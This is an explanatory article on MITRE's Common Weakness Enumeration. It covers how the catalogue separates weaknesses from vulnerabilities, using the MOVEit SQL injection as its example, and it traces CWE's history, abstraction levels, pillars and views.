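# Common Weakness Enumeration and the construction of software weakness taxonomies

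## Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the origin of the catalogue

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it with sponsorship from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Every entry has a number and describes its subject without reference to a particular product. CWE-89, for instance, covers code that lets a visitor's input change the meaning of a database command. The current release, CWE 5.0 of 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries in all, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other 521 are views and groupings, which arrange the weaknesses for different audiences, and retired entries that keep their numbers.

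In CWE, a weakness is a kind of flaw in design, code or configuration that can lead to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product. People in the security industry often confuse the two with each other, and with the attacks that exploit them and the damage that follows. Alec Summers, who leads the project at MITRE, argues in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that the industry talks about vulnerabilities by default, when it should ask what made the bad outcome possible.

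### One vulnerability taken apart

In May 2023 the criminal group CL0P began using SQL injection to break into MOVEit Transfer, a file-exchange program from Progress Software, and steal data from organisations that used it. CISA's *#StopRansomware*, a joint advisory with the FBI, dates the first attacks to 27 May.

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Web applications often build these commands by inserting text a visitor typed, such as a surname, into prewritten SQL. Apostrophes mark where a piece of text begins and ends, so even innocent input can break the command. *PLOVER* (Christey, 2006), the document from which CWE grew, gives the example of the name "O'Neill", which is valid in a text file but not in an SQL query. The apostrophe ends the text after the O, and the database treats "Neill" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by typing SQL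 after the apostrophe.

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* splits this sequence into four points in the code. The program reads the input at the interaction point and incorrectly checks it for dangerous characters at the crossover point. It then inserts the input into the query and sends the query to the database server at the trigger point, and the server processes the query at the activation point. The programmer's mistake is at the crossover point. The later steps work as written, but they treat the input as harmless because of the faulty check.

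The weakness in the MOVEit case is CWE-89, whose full name is "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')". It came second in MITRE's annual ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The full name is clumsy because it describes the programmer's mistake, whereas "SQL injection" describes the attack. "Neutralization" is MITRE's general term for ensuring, by any technique, that data has the right security properties before a program uses it. In its glossary, MITRE discourages more familiar words such as "sanitize", which has too many meanings in the industry, and "insecure", which doesn't identify the error.

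The MOVEit vulnerability is CVE-2023-34362, a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of individual vulnerabilities that MITRE launched in 1999. Each number has a public entry called a CVE Record. NVD's *CVE-2023-34362*, the page for this flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, names five MOVEit releases, from 2021.0.6 to 2023.0.1, and lists all versions before them as affected, including old, unsupported ones. Updating MOVEit removes this vulnerability but does not make the weakness any less common in other software. In May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a system for running websites, disclosed another vulnerability, CVE-2026-9082, which GCVE (2026) lists under the same weakness, CWE-89.

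A flaw must also be reachable to count as a vulnerability. Christey's original definition requires at least one "attack vector", meaning a set of steps and channels by which an attacker can make the product reach the faulty code. A badly built query that never receives outside input is still poor programming, but it is not a vulnerability under this definition.

The attack was CL0P's exploitation of the flaw in internet-facing MOVEit servers. The group infected the servers with LEMURLOOT, a web shell (a small program that lets an intruder control a server through web requests), and used it to take data from the databases behind them. MITRE catalogues general methods of attack separately, in the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). Fasold's *Know Your Weakest Link* presents CAPEC as the third member of a set with CVE and CWE.

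The consequence is what the flaw lets the attacker make the product do. For MOVEit, this included revealing the contents of the database and, depending on the database software, altering or deleting them. The same mistake can have different consequences depending on a product's surroundings. In Christey's example, a database also holds login details, so an injection that changes the database can then lead to stolen or altered credentials. The Drupal flaw affects sites that use PostgreSQL databases, and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Drupal Core* lists disclosure of information and, in some cases, higher privileges or execution of an attacker's code on the server. A catalogue sorted by consequence would therefore list the same programming mistake under several headings. Christey uses "consequence" to mean an action by the product, which excludes the harm to the people whose records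 CL0P took.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) gives the MOVEit flaw 9.8 under version 3.1. The score comes from a short string of ratings, which record that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with low complexity, and without an account or any action by a user. They also record that the effects stay within the security authority of the vulnerable component, and that the potential losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. None of these ratings concerns the kind of mistake in the code, so a different error that was as easy to exploit and as damaging would also score 9.8.

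### The bodies that keep the records

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to issue CVE Records, often the vendor of the affected product. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) counted more than 500 CNAs in May 2026. Drupal is a CNA and issued the record for its own flaw, while the NVD lists MITRE as the source of the MOVEit record.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the NVD, which adds data to CVE Records, including weaknesses and affected versions. CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which lists only vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-34362 (GCVE-0-2023-34362)* reproduces the KEV entry for MOVEit. CISA added the flaw on 2 June 2023, the day the NVD published its page, set 23 June as the deadline for applying the vendor's updates, and marked the flaw as known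 to be used in ransomware campaigns. The Drupal flaw entered KEV on 22 May 2026, two days after its disclosure.

All of these records concern particular products. The CWE number in a record lets an analyst compare the MOVEit and Drupal cases and ask why the same mistake keeps reaching customers.

### What an entry contains

A full entry for a weakness opens with its number, name and description, then lists its common consequences. The "modes of introduction" field records the stage of development at which the mistake tends to arise. The entry also gives short pieces of faulty code written for teaching and "observed examples", which are real vulnerabilities with their CVE numbers.

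The entry then lists detection methods and mitigations for that kind of mistake, which are useful even to a developer who has never heard of MOVEit. Progress's customers, by contrast, needed an update that repaired one product. For CWE-89, a software engineering course page at RIT accepts only properly used prepared statements as a mitigation. With a prepared statement, the program sends the database a command with gaps in it, then supplies the visitor's input separately to fill them. The database has already fixed the command's structure by then, so it treats an apostrophe in the input as ordinary text.

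Relationships connect the entry to broader and narrower weaknesses (CWE has four levels of abstraction) and to weaknesses that tend to occur before or after it. Mapping notes indicate whether analysts may use the entry to name the mistake behind a real vulnerability. Some entries exist only for navigation, and MITRE labels one of these "prohibited" on its *CWE VIEW* page.

CWE 5.0 added several fields to this design, including "Technical_Nuance", for explaining fine distinctions, and "Dimensions", for listing the aspects of a weakness that the entry is about, such as a behaviour, a resource or a type of technology. To describe when a mistake arises, editors can also now use stages specific to AI or hardware development, where the usual software stages fit badly. MITRE counts major changes to 1,179 existing entries in the release.

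Some entries are more complete than others. In April 2026, twenty years after the first draft, MITRE was still adding observed examples to more than 20 entries, and detection methods and mitigations to more than 20. It has also been adding a plain summary and a diagram to the top of entry pages, a few pages at a time, including five in CWE 5.0.

### How CWE grew out of CVE

The CVE team needed rough headings for its work from the start. *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007) lists some of them: bad authentication, buffer overflow, cryptographic error, denial of service, directory traversal, information leak and cross-site scripting. The headings already mixed errors with effects, since denial of service is an effect that many different errors can cause. This did little harm when the team was sorting incoming reports.

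The rough groupings used for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) became a problem when people tried to compare tools that search program code for security flaws. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, have many variants, and a tool may find some and miss others. Two vendors could both advertise "buffer overflow detection" and mean quite different things. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, an early proposal for the catalogue under another name, argued that the groupings were good enough for CVE but too rough to describe what code-checking tools do. NIST was then measuring such tools in its Software Assurance Metrics and Tool Evaluation (SAMATE) project, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE took part and revised its internal CVE groupings for that purpose in 2005.

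The Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (PLOVER), by Steve Christey of MITRE, extended a checklist that had circulated on security mailing lists between 2002 and 2004. Christey complained that earlier classifications dealt in high-level theory and missed much of the variety in current products, so he started from actual cases and grouped them into broader types. The version of 15 March 2006 has 290 types of flaw and more than 1,400 examples with CVE numbers; MITRE's later accounts give more than 1,500. Christey called the types "WIFFs", for weakness, idiosyncrasy, flaw or fault, which suggests that the vocabulary was still unsettled.

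Two other documents supplied much of the rest. CLASP (Comprehensive, Lightweight Application Security Process), a method for bringing security into the early stages of development, contributed over 90 concepts. John Viega wrote it at the company Secure Software in 2005. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, by Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw, presents a taxonomy meant to be simple enough to teach developers the common coding errors. Two of the three worked at Fortify Software, which sold a code-checking tool. The paper added over 110 concepts, and its arrangement survives as a CWE view for developers. PLOVER contributed about 300 concepts, so most of the raw material came from vulnerabilities already found in real products. MITRE's *Sources* page lists further taxonomies going back to 1976.

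The first draft of CWE listed almost 500 weaknesses. The three main sources had supplied about that many concepts between them, and the editors also drew on thirteen smaller sources, so some of the concepts must have been duplicates. Sixteen organisations, most of them sellers of security tools or services, then agreed to share what their products looked for. Their non-disclosure agreements let MITRE publish the merged result without revealing who had contributed what. Draft 5, in December 2006, had over 600 entries.

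According to *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, MITRE's 20th anniversary report on the programme (September 2026), the first draft appeared on the CVE website on 15 March 2006, the catalogue got its own site on 22 September, and version 1.0 followed in September 2008. Hardware weaknesses were added in 2020, as MITRE's *History* records, after problems such as Meltdown and Spectre had drawn attention to flaws in processors.

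CWE's first draft thus contained about half of its present weaknesses. The number of known vulnerabilities has grown far faster. In 2007, Martin and colleagues reported that the CVE team had analysed over 20,000. By CWE's fifteenth anniversary, Fasold counted 165,518, and the 2025 Top 25 alone drew on 39,080 records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). This is what one would expect if most new vulnerabilities repeat old mistakes, and it is the main reason to think a catalogue of weaknesses is worth having. But a catalogue slow to admit new entries would show the same pattern, so the figures alone can't show how complete CWE is.

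### Who uses the numbers

CWE was first used for code-checking tools. NIST planned to organise its test programs by CWE number. The programs would contain planted weaknesses, to show which tools found them, and correct code that closely resembled faulty code, to show which tools raised false alarms. Martin and colleagues expected buyers to compare tools by the CWE entries they covered, and government departments to include CWE numbers in contracts.

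Much of this has happened. The glossary of HackenProof, a security company, describes scanners that attach CWE-89 to a suspect database query, so that a team can compare findings across tools and over time. It also describes coding standards that link each rule to the weaknesses it prevents, and procurement frameworks that call for controls against particular weaknesses. A vendor's glossary is weak evidence of how often buyers request such controls. The use in coding standards is easier to confirm, because CWE 5.0 has a new view for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) secure coding guide for Python.

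Help Net Security reports that more CVE Records now carry a CWE number from the CNA that issued them, and that this tends to give more precise information about causes. CWE's users need different things from the catalogue. A toolmaker needs entries fine enough to separate one buffer overflow from another, while an analyst filing a record needs to quickly find a single entry that fits. MITRE made some allowance for this in version 1.0, in 2008, by publishing the same weaknesses in two arrangements, one based on development concepts and the other on research concepts.

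## The four levels of abstraction

MITRE assigns each weakness in CWE one of four levels of abstraction. From most general to most specific, they are pillar, class, base and variant. Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) is a pillar, and a developer who knows only that a program contains one has almost no idea where to look. Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467) is a variant. It describes one specific mistake in languages such as C, where a programmer wants the size of some data but gets the size of the pointer that holds its address.

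A pillar describes a mistake as abstractly as possible, without implying where it occurs or what it affects. A class is still very abstract and usually applies to any language or technology. A base has enough detail to work out specific ways to detect and prevent the mistake. A variant applies to a certain type of product, usually one that involves a particular language or technology.

MITRE also distinguishes the levels by counting how many of five dimensions an entry specifies: behaviour, property, resource, technology and language. The more it specifies, the lower its level.

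| Level | Dimensions an entry typically specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | No number given | Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) |
| Class | One or two of behaviour, property and resource | Uncontrolled Resource Consumption (CWE-400) |
| Base | Two or three of all five | Use of Externally-Controlled Format String (CWE-134) |
| Variant | Three to five of all five | Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type (CWE-467) |

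Classes are easy to confuse with categories, so MITRE renamed categories "groupings" in CWE 5.0. A class is a weakness because it describes a mistake, while a grouping only collects entries that have something in common, such as a place on an old Top 25 list.

### Behaviours, resources and properties

Three of the dimensions come from vulnerability theory, a vocabulary for analysing vulnerabilities that MITRE has been developing since 2005. *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009) aims to replace terms such as "input validation" and "denial of service", which it describes as vague and heavily abused.

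In this model, a product provides features by performing behaviours on resources. A file-transfer server, for example, has two main features, uploading and downloading. To provide a download, it checks the user's identity, opens a data connection, converts the file to the format the user's program requested and sends it. These actions are behaviours, while the file and the connection are resources.

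A property is a security-relevant attribute of a resource or behaviour. Behaviours preserve or change the properties of the resources they act on. Encoding a binary file as text changes the file's form but keeps it equivalent to the original. Verifying that a visitor's input contains only letters and numbers gives the input the property "alphanumeric", which later code can rely on. If the check is faulty, as at the crossover point in an SQL injection, later code relies on a property that the input does not have.

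Christey and Harris also distinguish between a protection that the developer never added and one that was added incorrectly. In entry names, MITRE uses "Missing" for the first, "Incorrect" for the second, and "Improper" to cover both. So "Improper Neutralization" doesn't specify whether the developer forgot to make the input safe or tried and failed.

### CWE-134 word by word

A format string is a template for output. The C function printf, for example, can take the template "%d items" and a number, and it prints the number in place of "%d". CWE-134 covers programs that let an outsider supply the template.

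MITRE parses the name "Use of Externally-Controlled Format String" as a behaviour ("use of"), a property ("externally-controlled") and a resource ("format string"). Programs routinely use format strings and often handle externally controlled text safely. The weakness occurs only when all three parts are present.

Christey and Harris include this mistake in "Bug Barrel", a ten-line guestbook program they wrote to contain at least ten weaknesses. Bug Barrel reads each line of a file of visitors' messages and passes it to printf as the template. If a message contains placeholders, the program supplies no values to fill them, so printf takes whatever is on the stack, the area of memory where running functions keep their working data. An attacker can use "%x" to read this memory and "%n", which stores the number of characters printed so far, to write to it.

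The name specifies three dimensions, which fits a base. It does not specify a language or technology, and the weakness is possible in any language with format strings, although it is most common in C and C++. MITRE's *CWE-134* nevertheless gives quite specific advice. Programmers should pass a fixed template that users cannot control, avoid functions that support "%n" where they can, and raise the compiler's warning level. Tools that analyse source code find the mistake well, but testing a program from the outside is less effective because the faulty calls are often in code that logs rare errors.

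The class Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere (CWE-668) is one level up and covers any resource that a product makes available to people who should not have it. Christey and Harris also place information leaks and poorly protected passwords under this class. No compiler warning could catch all of these weaknesses, so most of the useful advice on format strings appears only at the base level.

### The ten pillars

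Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE 1000*, a guide to the full hierarchy of weaknesses, lists ten pillars. CWE 5.0 changed none of their names.

- Improper Access Control (CWE-284): the product lets someone reach a resource without authorisation.
- Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities (CWE-435): each component works on its own, but the combination is unsafe.
- Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime (CWE-664): the product mishandles something while creating, using or releasing it.
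- Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682): the product computes a wrong result and then relies on it.
- Insufficient Control Flow Management (CWE-691): code runs in the wrong order, at the wrong time or too often.
- Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693): a defence is absent, too weak or not applied.
- Incorrect Comparison (CWE-697): the product compares two things wrongly when security depends on the answer.
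- Improper Check or Handling of Exceptional Conditions (CWE-703): the product does not notice or cope with unusual events.
- Improper Neutralization (CWE-707): the product accepts or passes on data without making sure that it is well formed and safe.
- Improper Adherence to Coding Standards (CWE-710): the code breaks rules of good practice in ways that can lead to vulnerabilities.

The branches below the pillars vary in size. In Risk Based Prioritization's diagram of the hierarchy, some are six entries deep, while Incorrect Calculation has the fewest descendants and is four deep. There are only four levels of abstraction, so a branch six entries deep must repeat levels. Both branches below have one class under another.

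### An injection branch

The SQL injection in MOVEit belongs under the pillar Improper Neutralization. MITRE's *CWE-707* specifies only a behaviour, "neutralization", and a property of that behaviour, "improper". At this level there are four general remedies: check the data, transform it into a safe form, let the user choose only from values the program already holds, or refuse to process it. An automated tool can trace data from where it enters a program to where it reaches another component, but MITRE says only that this will find "some instances". The entry does not list which components to watch or which characters are dangerous.

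The class CWE-74, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component, adds a resource. Special elements are characters or words that separate one part of a message from another, as the apostrophe does in SQL. A designer can now look for every place where the product builds a message for another component to interpret, and keep instructions and data apart there. A list of dangerous characters is still impossible at this level because which characters are dangerous depends on the component. For example, a space separates the arguments of a shell command but has no special meaning in the body of a web page.

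CWE-943, another class below it, narrows the output to queries for a data store, so a reviewer can concentrate on the code that builds them. The class still covers several query languages with different syntax, so the reviewer cannot tell from it which characters need attention.

The base weakness CWE-89 is specific to SQL. At this level, prepared statements become the obvious remedy because they are a feature of SQL databases. A code-checking tool can also look for the definite pattern of outside input becoming part of the text of an SQL command.

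The variant CWE-564 concerns Hibernate, a Java library that stores a program's objects in a database and has its own query language, HQL. In CWE 5.0, MITRE renamed the entry from "SQL Injection: Hibernate" to "Use of Hibernate with HQL/SQL Query String Containing External Input". The new name covers all five dimensions: a behaviour (use), a resource (the query string), a property (containing external input), a technology (Hibernate) and a language (HQL or SQL). A tool can search for the Hibernate functions that accept a query as text, and a developer can fix each call with Hibernate's own parameters.

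The same release removed the popular names of the attacks, "('Injection')" and "('SQL Injection')", from the ends of the names of CWE-74 and CWE-89.

### A memory branch

Buffer overflows belong under the pillar Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime (CWE-664). In CWE 4.18 (September 2025), MITRE's entry for this pillar listed only one mitigation, using code analysis to check for resources that the program never releases. This does not help against a buffer overflow, where the program still holds the memory but writes outside it.

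The class CWE-118, Incorrect Access of Indexable Resource, narrows the resource to things that a program accesses by position, such as an array. The basic precaution is therefore to check that a position is within the limits before using it.

The class below it, CWE-119, specifies a memory buffer, a block of memory set aside for some data. A team can now avoid the problem by choosing a language that checks the buffer's limits automatically. If it has to use C or C++, it can test the program with tools that monitor every access to memory.

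The next level is the base CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write. CWE-119 covers both reading and writing outside a buffer. A stray read can reveal secrets, while a stray write can corrupt data or let an attacker take over the program. For writes, a programmer should compare the length of the incoming data with the space at the destination before copying. Bug Barrel skips this check and appends text from a visitor's request to a filename, using a function that never checks whether the result will fit.

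The variant CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow, adds that the buffer is on the stack. The stack also holds the address where the program should continue when the current function ends, so an attacker who overwrites this address can redirect the program. Compilers can defend against this by placing a known value, called a canary, between the buffers and the address. If the value has changed when the function ends, the program stops. This check does not protect buffers on the heap, the area for memory that a program requests as it runs. CWE has a separate variant for heap overflows, CWE-122.

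An analyst cannot always determine the most specific entry. As Christey and Harris point out, Bug Barrel's ten lines do not show where the program reserved the memory for the filename. Someone with only this code could identify the overflow but could not tell whether it was on the stack or the heap.

### Where the rule strains

The ranges in the counting rule overlap, so an entry with two dimensions could be a class or a base, and an entry with three could be a base or a variant. In its examples, MITRE parses CWE-495, Private Data Structure Returned From A Public Method, as a behaviour (return), a resource (data structure) and a property (private). It classifies CWE-495 as a variant but CWE-134, which has the same three dimensions, as a base.

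This is probably because only some programming languages distinguish private from public parts of a program, which makes language an unstated fourth dimension of CWE-495. MITRE does count an implied language for the sizeof() variant, so the number of dimensions depends on how much the person counting infers from a weakness's name.

It is also unclear what counts as one dimension. In its older examples, MITRE treats words like "improper" and "uncontrolled" as the issue itself and does not count them, but CWE 5.0 lists "improper" as a property of the behaviour. GCVE's *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer* is a database page for CWE-119, a class that has four values if "improper" is counted: a behaviour (restriction of operations), a property of the behaviour (improper), a resource (memory buffer) and a property of the resource (within the bounds). That is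 too many for a class, unless each property counts as part of the thing it describes.

The counting rule also doesn't account for the levels in the memory branch. From CWE-119 to CWE-121, the behaviour narrows from any operation to writing, and the resource narrows from any buffer to one on the stack. These steps add detail but no new dimension, yet the level changes twice. The rule is best taken as a description of what entries at each level tend to look like. The practical test in the definition of a base, whether a reader can work out specific methods of detection and prevention, seems a better guide to where an entry belongs.

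Levels also change between releases. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.0 and Version 4.1* shows that CWE-129, Improper Validation of Array Index, went from base to variant in June 2020. The same release added a more general base above it, CWE-1285, which covers any index, position or offset in input. CWE-129 still described the same mistake, so an entry's level depends partly on which other entries exist.

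This was the only change of level among the 1,252 entries in version 4.0, but larger revisions have moved more entries. Between Draft 9, of April 2008, and version 1.0 that September, MITRE changed the type of 22 entries, including CWE-664. Not all of these were changes of level, because the type field also records whether an entry is a weakness at all. In version 4.0, released on 24 February 2020, CWE-664 changed type again and CWE-707 also changed, probably because MITRE promoted both from class to pillar. MITRE's *Differences between Version 3.0 and Version 4.0* counts 228 new entries and 854 with major changes. Anyone who compares the levels of reported weaknesses over several years needs to use a single version of CWE throughout.

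MITRE says that a pillar is a weakness because it describes a mistake, but it also writes, on its page for the full hierarchy in CWE 4.18, that "categories and pillars exist to group weaknesses". Some pillars do little more than that grouping. MITRE considers some of them too abstract to fit well in its arrangement for developers, and it discourages analysts from using pillars to label real vulnerabilities.

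Christey and Harris attribute weaknesses in general to the lack of an appropriate protection mechanism. If they are right, nearly every CWE entry could go under the pillar Protection Mechanism Failure, and its name does little to distinguish the entries placed there from those under the other nine pillars.

CWE-664 is broad in another way. In version 4.18 it had 27 entries directly beneath it: 17 classes, seven bases and three variants. One of the variants, which concerns only Java's clone() method, has no class or base between it and the pillar. MITRE acknowledges in a maintenance note that CWE-664 needs more work. Some of the entries below it correspond to stages in a resource's life, such as initialisation and release, but others, such as Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, do not.

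The note also mentions problems with "layering". In vulnerability theory, an analyst can describe the same code at the system, code or application layer. Christey and Harris give the example of a program that tries to drop its special privileges without checking whether it succeeded. The mistake is an unchecked return value (CWE-252) at the code layer and an improper check for dropped privileges (CWE-273) at the application layer. Memory, program variables and cookies also belong to different layers, but CWE-664 has to cover them all because they are all resources.

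Lower entries can have the same problem. MITRE's glossary gives "insecure temporary file" as an example of what people think of as one weakness but is really several. For instance, the file might have the wrong permissions, or two processes might compete to use it. CWE still had a weakness entry with this name, CWE-377, until MITRE retired it in CWE 5.0.

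## Views, parent-child links and chains

The injection and memory branches belong to one arrangement of CWE, the full hierarchy under the ten pillars. MITRE publishes dozens of other arrangements, which it calls views. A weakness keeps its number and description in every view that includes it, but it can have a different parent in each, and many views leave it out.

### One pool of entries

Before Draft 8, CWE had a single, roughly hierarchical structure. According to *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008), this structure came from several earlier taxonomies, and its many successive maintainers classified similar weaknesses inconsistently. As a result, users struggled to find the entries they needed, and editors sometimes added duplicate entries.

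Draft 8 still had some of these problems. Its "Web Problems" heading included HTTP request smuggling, in which an attacker exploits two servers' disagreement about where a web request ends. But it left out one of the best-known web flaws, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in other visitors' browsers.

MITRE keeps one pool of weaknesses and arranges it into different views for different readers. The two main structures for a view are slices and graphs. A slice is a flat list of entries with something in common. One slice lists code quality faults that affect security only indirectly, and another lists 67 retired entries. A graph also records links between its entries, so a reader can move from a general entry to more specific ones.

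A view is only a selection of weaknesses, so MITRE can correct one without rewriting the weaknesses themselves. It did this in January 2026, after publishing a view of the 2025 Top 25 with some wrong members. MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.19 and Version 4.19.1* lists four memberships removed and four added, with no changes to descriptions.

### Groupings and classes

Most graph views use groupings as headings. In the view for developers, the grouping "Authentication Errors" (CWE-1211) collects mistakes in code that verifies who a user is. The class "Improper Authentication" (CWE-287) is one particular mistake, accepting a claimed identity without enough proof.

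Before CWE 5.0, CWE-1211 was a "category", which was easy to confuse with a class. Confusing the two can lead to bad records because, according to *CWE Views* in Risk Based Prioritization, analysts should never use a category to label a vulnerability.

The new name causes some work for CWE's users. Programs written for the old data format look for an element named "Category", which the new format doesn't have. MITRE therefore released CWE 4.21 on the same day as CWE 5.0, with parallel content in the old format, though some of the new information appears there only in notes or in reduced form.

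Adding the new entries in CWE 5.0 to the totals for version 4.20 gives 396 groupings and 58 views. In November 2024, version 4.16 had 374 groupings and 940 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16*. Since then, the number of groupings has grown by 22 and the number of weaknesses by 16. New views tend to add groupings of their own, and all nine new groupings in CWE 5.0 belong to the view for OpenSSF's Python guide.

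### The main views

Five views cover most uses of the catalogue.

| View | Intended for | Weaknesses included | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, Complete Weakness Hierarchy | Research and the upkeep of CWE | All | Ten pillars, up to six levels deep |
| 699, Software Development | Developers and teachers | 399 of 944 (version 4.20) | 40 groupings, each with a flat list |
| 1003, Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities | Vulnerability databases | 130 of 943 (version 4.17) | Two levels, no groupings |
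| 1194, Hardware Design | Hardware designers and teachers | 110 of 944 (version 4.19) | 13 groupings, mostly with flat lists |
| 1400, Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends | Researchers who study trends | All | 22 groupings, with each weakness in only one |

View 1000 was called "Research Concepts" until CWE 5.0. To build it, Christey and colleagues asked which behaviour goes wrong in each weakness and which resource it affects. They ignored how a tool might detect the weakness, when it arises, how common it is and what damage it does.

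One of their examples is CWE-560, which concerns the Unix function umask(). This function takes a number for the permissions new files should not have, while a related function, chmod(), takes a number for the permissions a file should have. A programmer who confuses the two can create files that the wrong people can open. In Draft 8, the entry's only parent was a heading for misused arguments. Christey's team removed the details about Unix and C, which left a function call with a wrongly specified argument. CWE already had a weakness for that, CWE-687, which became the parent in view 1000. The old heading remained a parent in the developers' view.

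This method also exposed duplicates. In C, a zero byte called a null terminator marks the end of a piece of text. CWE had one entry for miscalculating the terminator, under Incorrect Calculation, and another for handling it improperly, under a heading for special characters. The new view placed them side by side because both described the same behaviour and the same resource.

View 699 uses headings that developers already know, such as "User Session Errors". According to MITRE's page for the view, *Software Development*, the view keeps mostly to the base level and leaves out most classes and variants. Stack-based Buffer Overflow (CWE-121) is a variant, so a developer who browses this view won't find it. MITRE suggests starting from the entries the view includes and following their links up or down.

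View 1003 is the second smallest of the five, after the hardware view. MITRE created it in 2015, and NIST supplied many of the links. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes it as intentionally incomplete, because a short list of common weaknesses is easier to use. Because the view is restricted to two levels, command injection (CWE-77) and operating-system command injection (CWE-78) are both directly under CWE-74, although the second is a special case of the first. CWE-121 is missing here too, so an analyst who uses only this view has to file a stack overflow under a broader weakness, which affects rankings of weaknesses.

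Most groupings in MITRE's *Hardware Design* view cover parts or stages of a chip's design. The view lists semiconductor defects (CWE-1248) under two groupings, one for manufacturing and one for physical access. It also includes some weaknesses that apply to software, such as Incorrect Default Permissions (CWE-276), whose description still refers to the permissions of installed files.

MITRE added View 1400 in 2023 for counting weaknesses. MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends* states that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic", but puts each in a single grouping to simplify some kinds of analysis. A researcher can then add up the groupings without counting any weakness twice. The sizes of the groupings mean little by themselves, because some parts of CWE are more developed than others, and some groupings include many variants while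 others stop at a more general level.

MITRE continues to add views for new audiences, including one for AI products, CWE-1448, in April 2026.

### SQL injection in three views

In view 1000, the parent of SQL injection (CWE-89) is CWE-943, the class for queries to any data store. The parent of CWE-943 is CWE-74, the class for special elements in output. View 1003 omits CWE-943, so CWE-89 is directly under CWE-74. In view 700, which preserves the taxonomy from *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, SQL injection belongs to the "input validation" kingdom.

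Leaving out CWE-943 only shortens the path to the top, but putting SQL injection under input validation changes what the hierarchy implies about the mistake. *A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) treats input validation as a protection whose failure may lead to SQL injection. View 1000 therefore records a causal link between the two instead of classifying SQL injection as a kind of validation failure.

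A correct input check would accept the name "O'Neill", but the name would still break a badly built query, so the fault is in how the program builds the command. The heading "input validation" may still be a sensible place to start for a developer looking for ways to prevent injection.

### More than one parent

When CWE 1.0 came out in 2008, Christey compared the shapes of views 700, 699 and 1000. The comparison covered only entries with parent-child links in each view.

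| Measure | View 700 | View 699 | View 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 97 | 672 | 622 |
| Entries at the top | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Maximum depth | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Average number of children | 11.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Largest number of children | 28 | 21 | 26 |
| Average number of parents | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Largest number of parents | 1 | 3 | 3 |

View 700 had few top-level headings because its creators wanted a number that people could easily remember. The limit didn't apply further down, where the input validation kingdom alone had 28 members. View 699 had nine levels, but it had only two entries at the top and hardly branched for the first couple of levels, so Christey considered it about as deep as view 1000.

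The average number of parents per entry was highest in view 1000, at 1.2, which is surprising because MITRE tried to avoid overlap in this view. Christey expected some entries in view 699 to have several parents because that view had so many categories. For view 1000, he conceded that "further work is needed". No entry had more than three parents, so the average implies that roughly a tenth to a fifth of the entries in view 1000 had more than one.

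Both views have changed a lot since then. View 699 now has 439 entries, including its groupings, on only two levels. Much of this change probably came with version 4.0 in 2020, when MITRE renamed the view and revised its links. View 1000 has grown to include all 956 weaknesses, but its top-level entries have fallen from twelve to ten. Its deepest branches have six levels.

View 1000 also still has entries with several parents. Use of Hard-coded Credentials (CWE-798) covers passwords and keys that a programmer writes into the product itself. *CWE Views* gives it three parents, each under a different pillar:

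- Use of Weak Credentials (CWE-1391), under Improper Access Control: anyone who learns the password can get in.
- Lack of Administrator Control over Security (CWE-671), under Improper Adherence to Coding Standards: the customer can't change the password.
- Use of Invariant Value in Changing Context (CWE-344), under Protection Mechanism Failure: the password stays the same where it should vary.

All three are reasonable descriptions of the same mistake. View 1000 is a directed acyclic graph, which means that links run from parent to child and no path leads back to its starting point. Unlike an entry in a tree, which has at most one parent, an entry in this graph can have several parents and therefore several paths from the top.

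Multiple parents help with searching, because someone who starts from access control and someone who starts from coding standards can both reach CWE-798. They also make counting harder. If an analyst adds up vulnerabilities by pillar, a single hard-coded password is counted in three totals, so the totals add up to more than the number of vulnerabilities. The analyst can choose one parent for each entry, divide the count among the parents or use view 1400. Each choice gives a different result for which kinds of mistake are most common.

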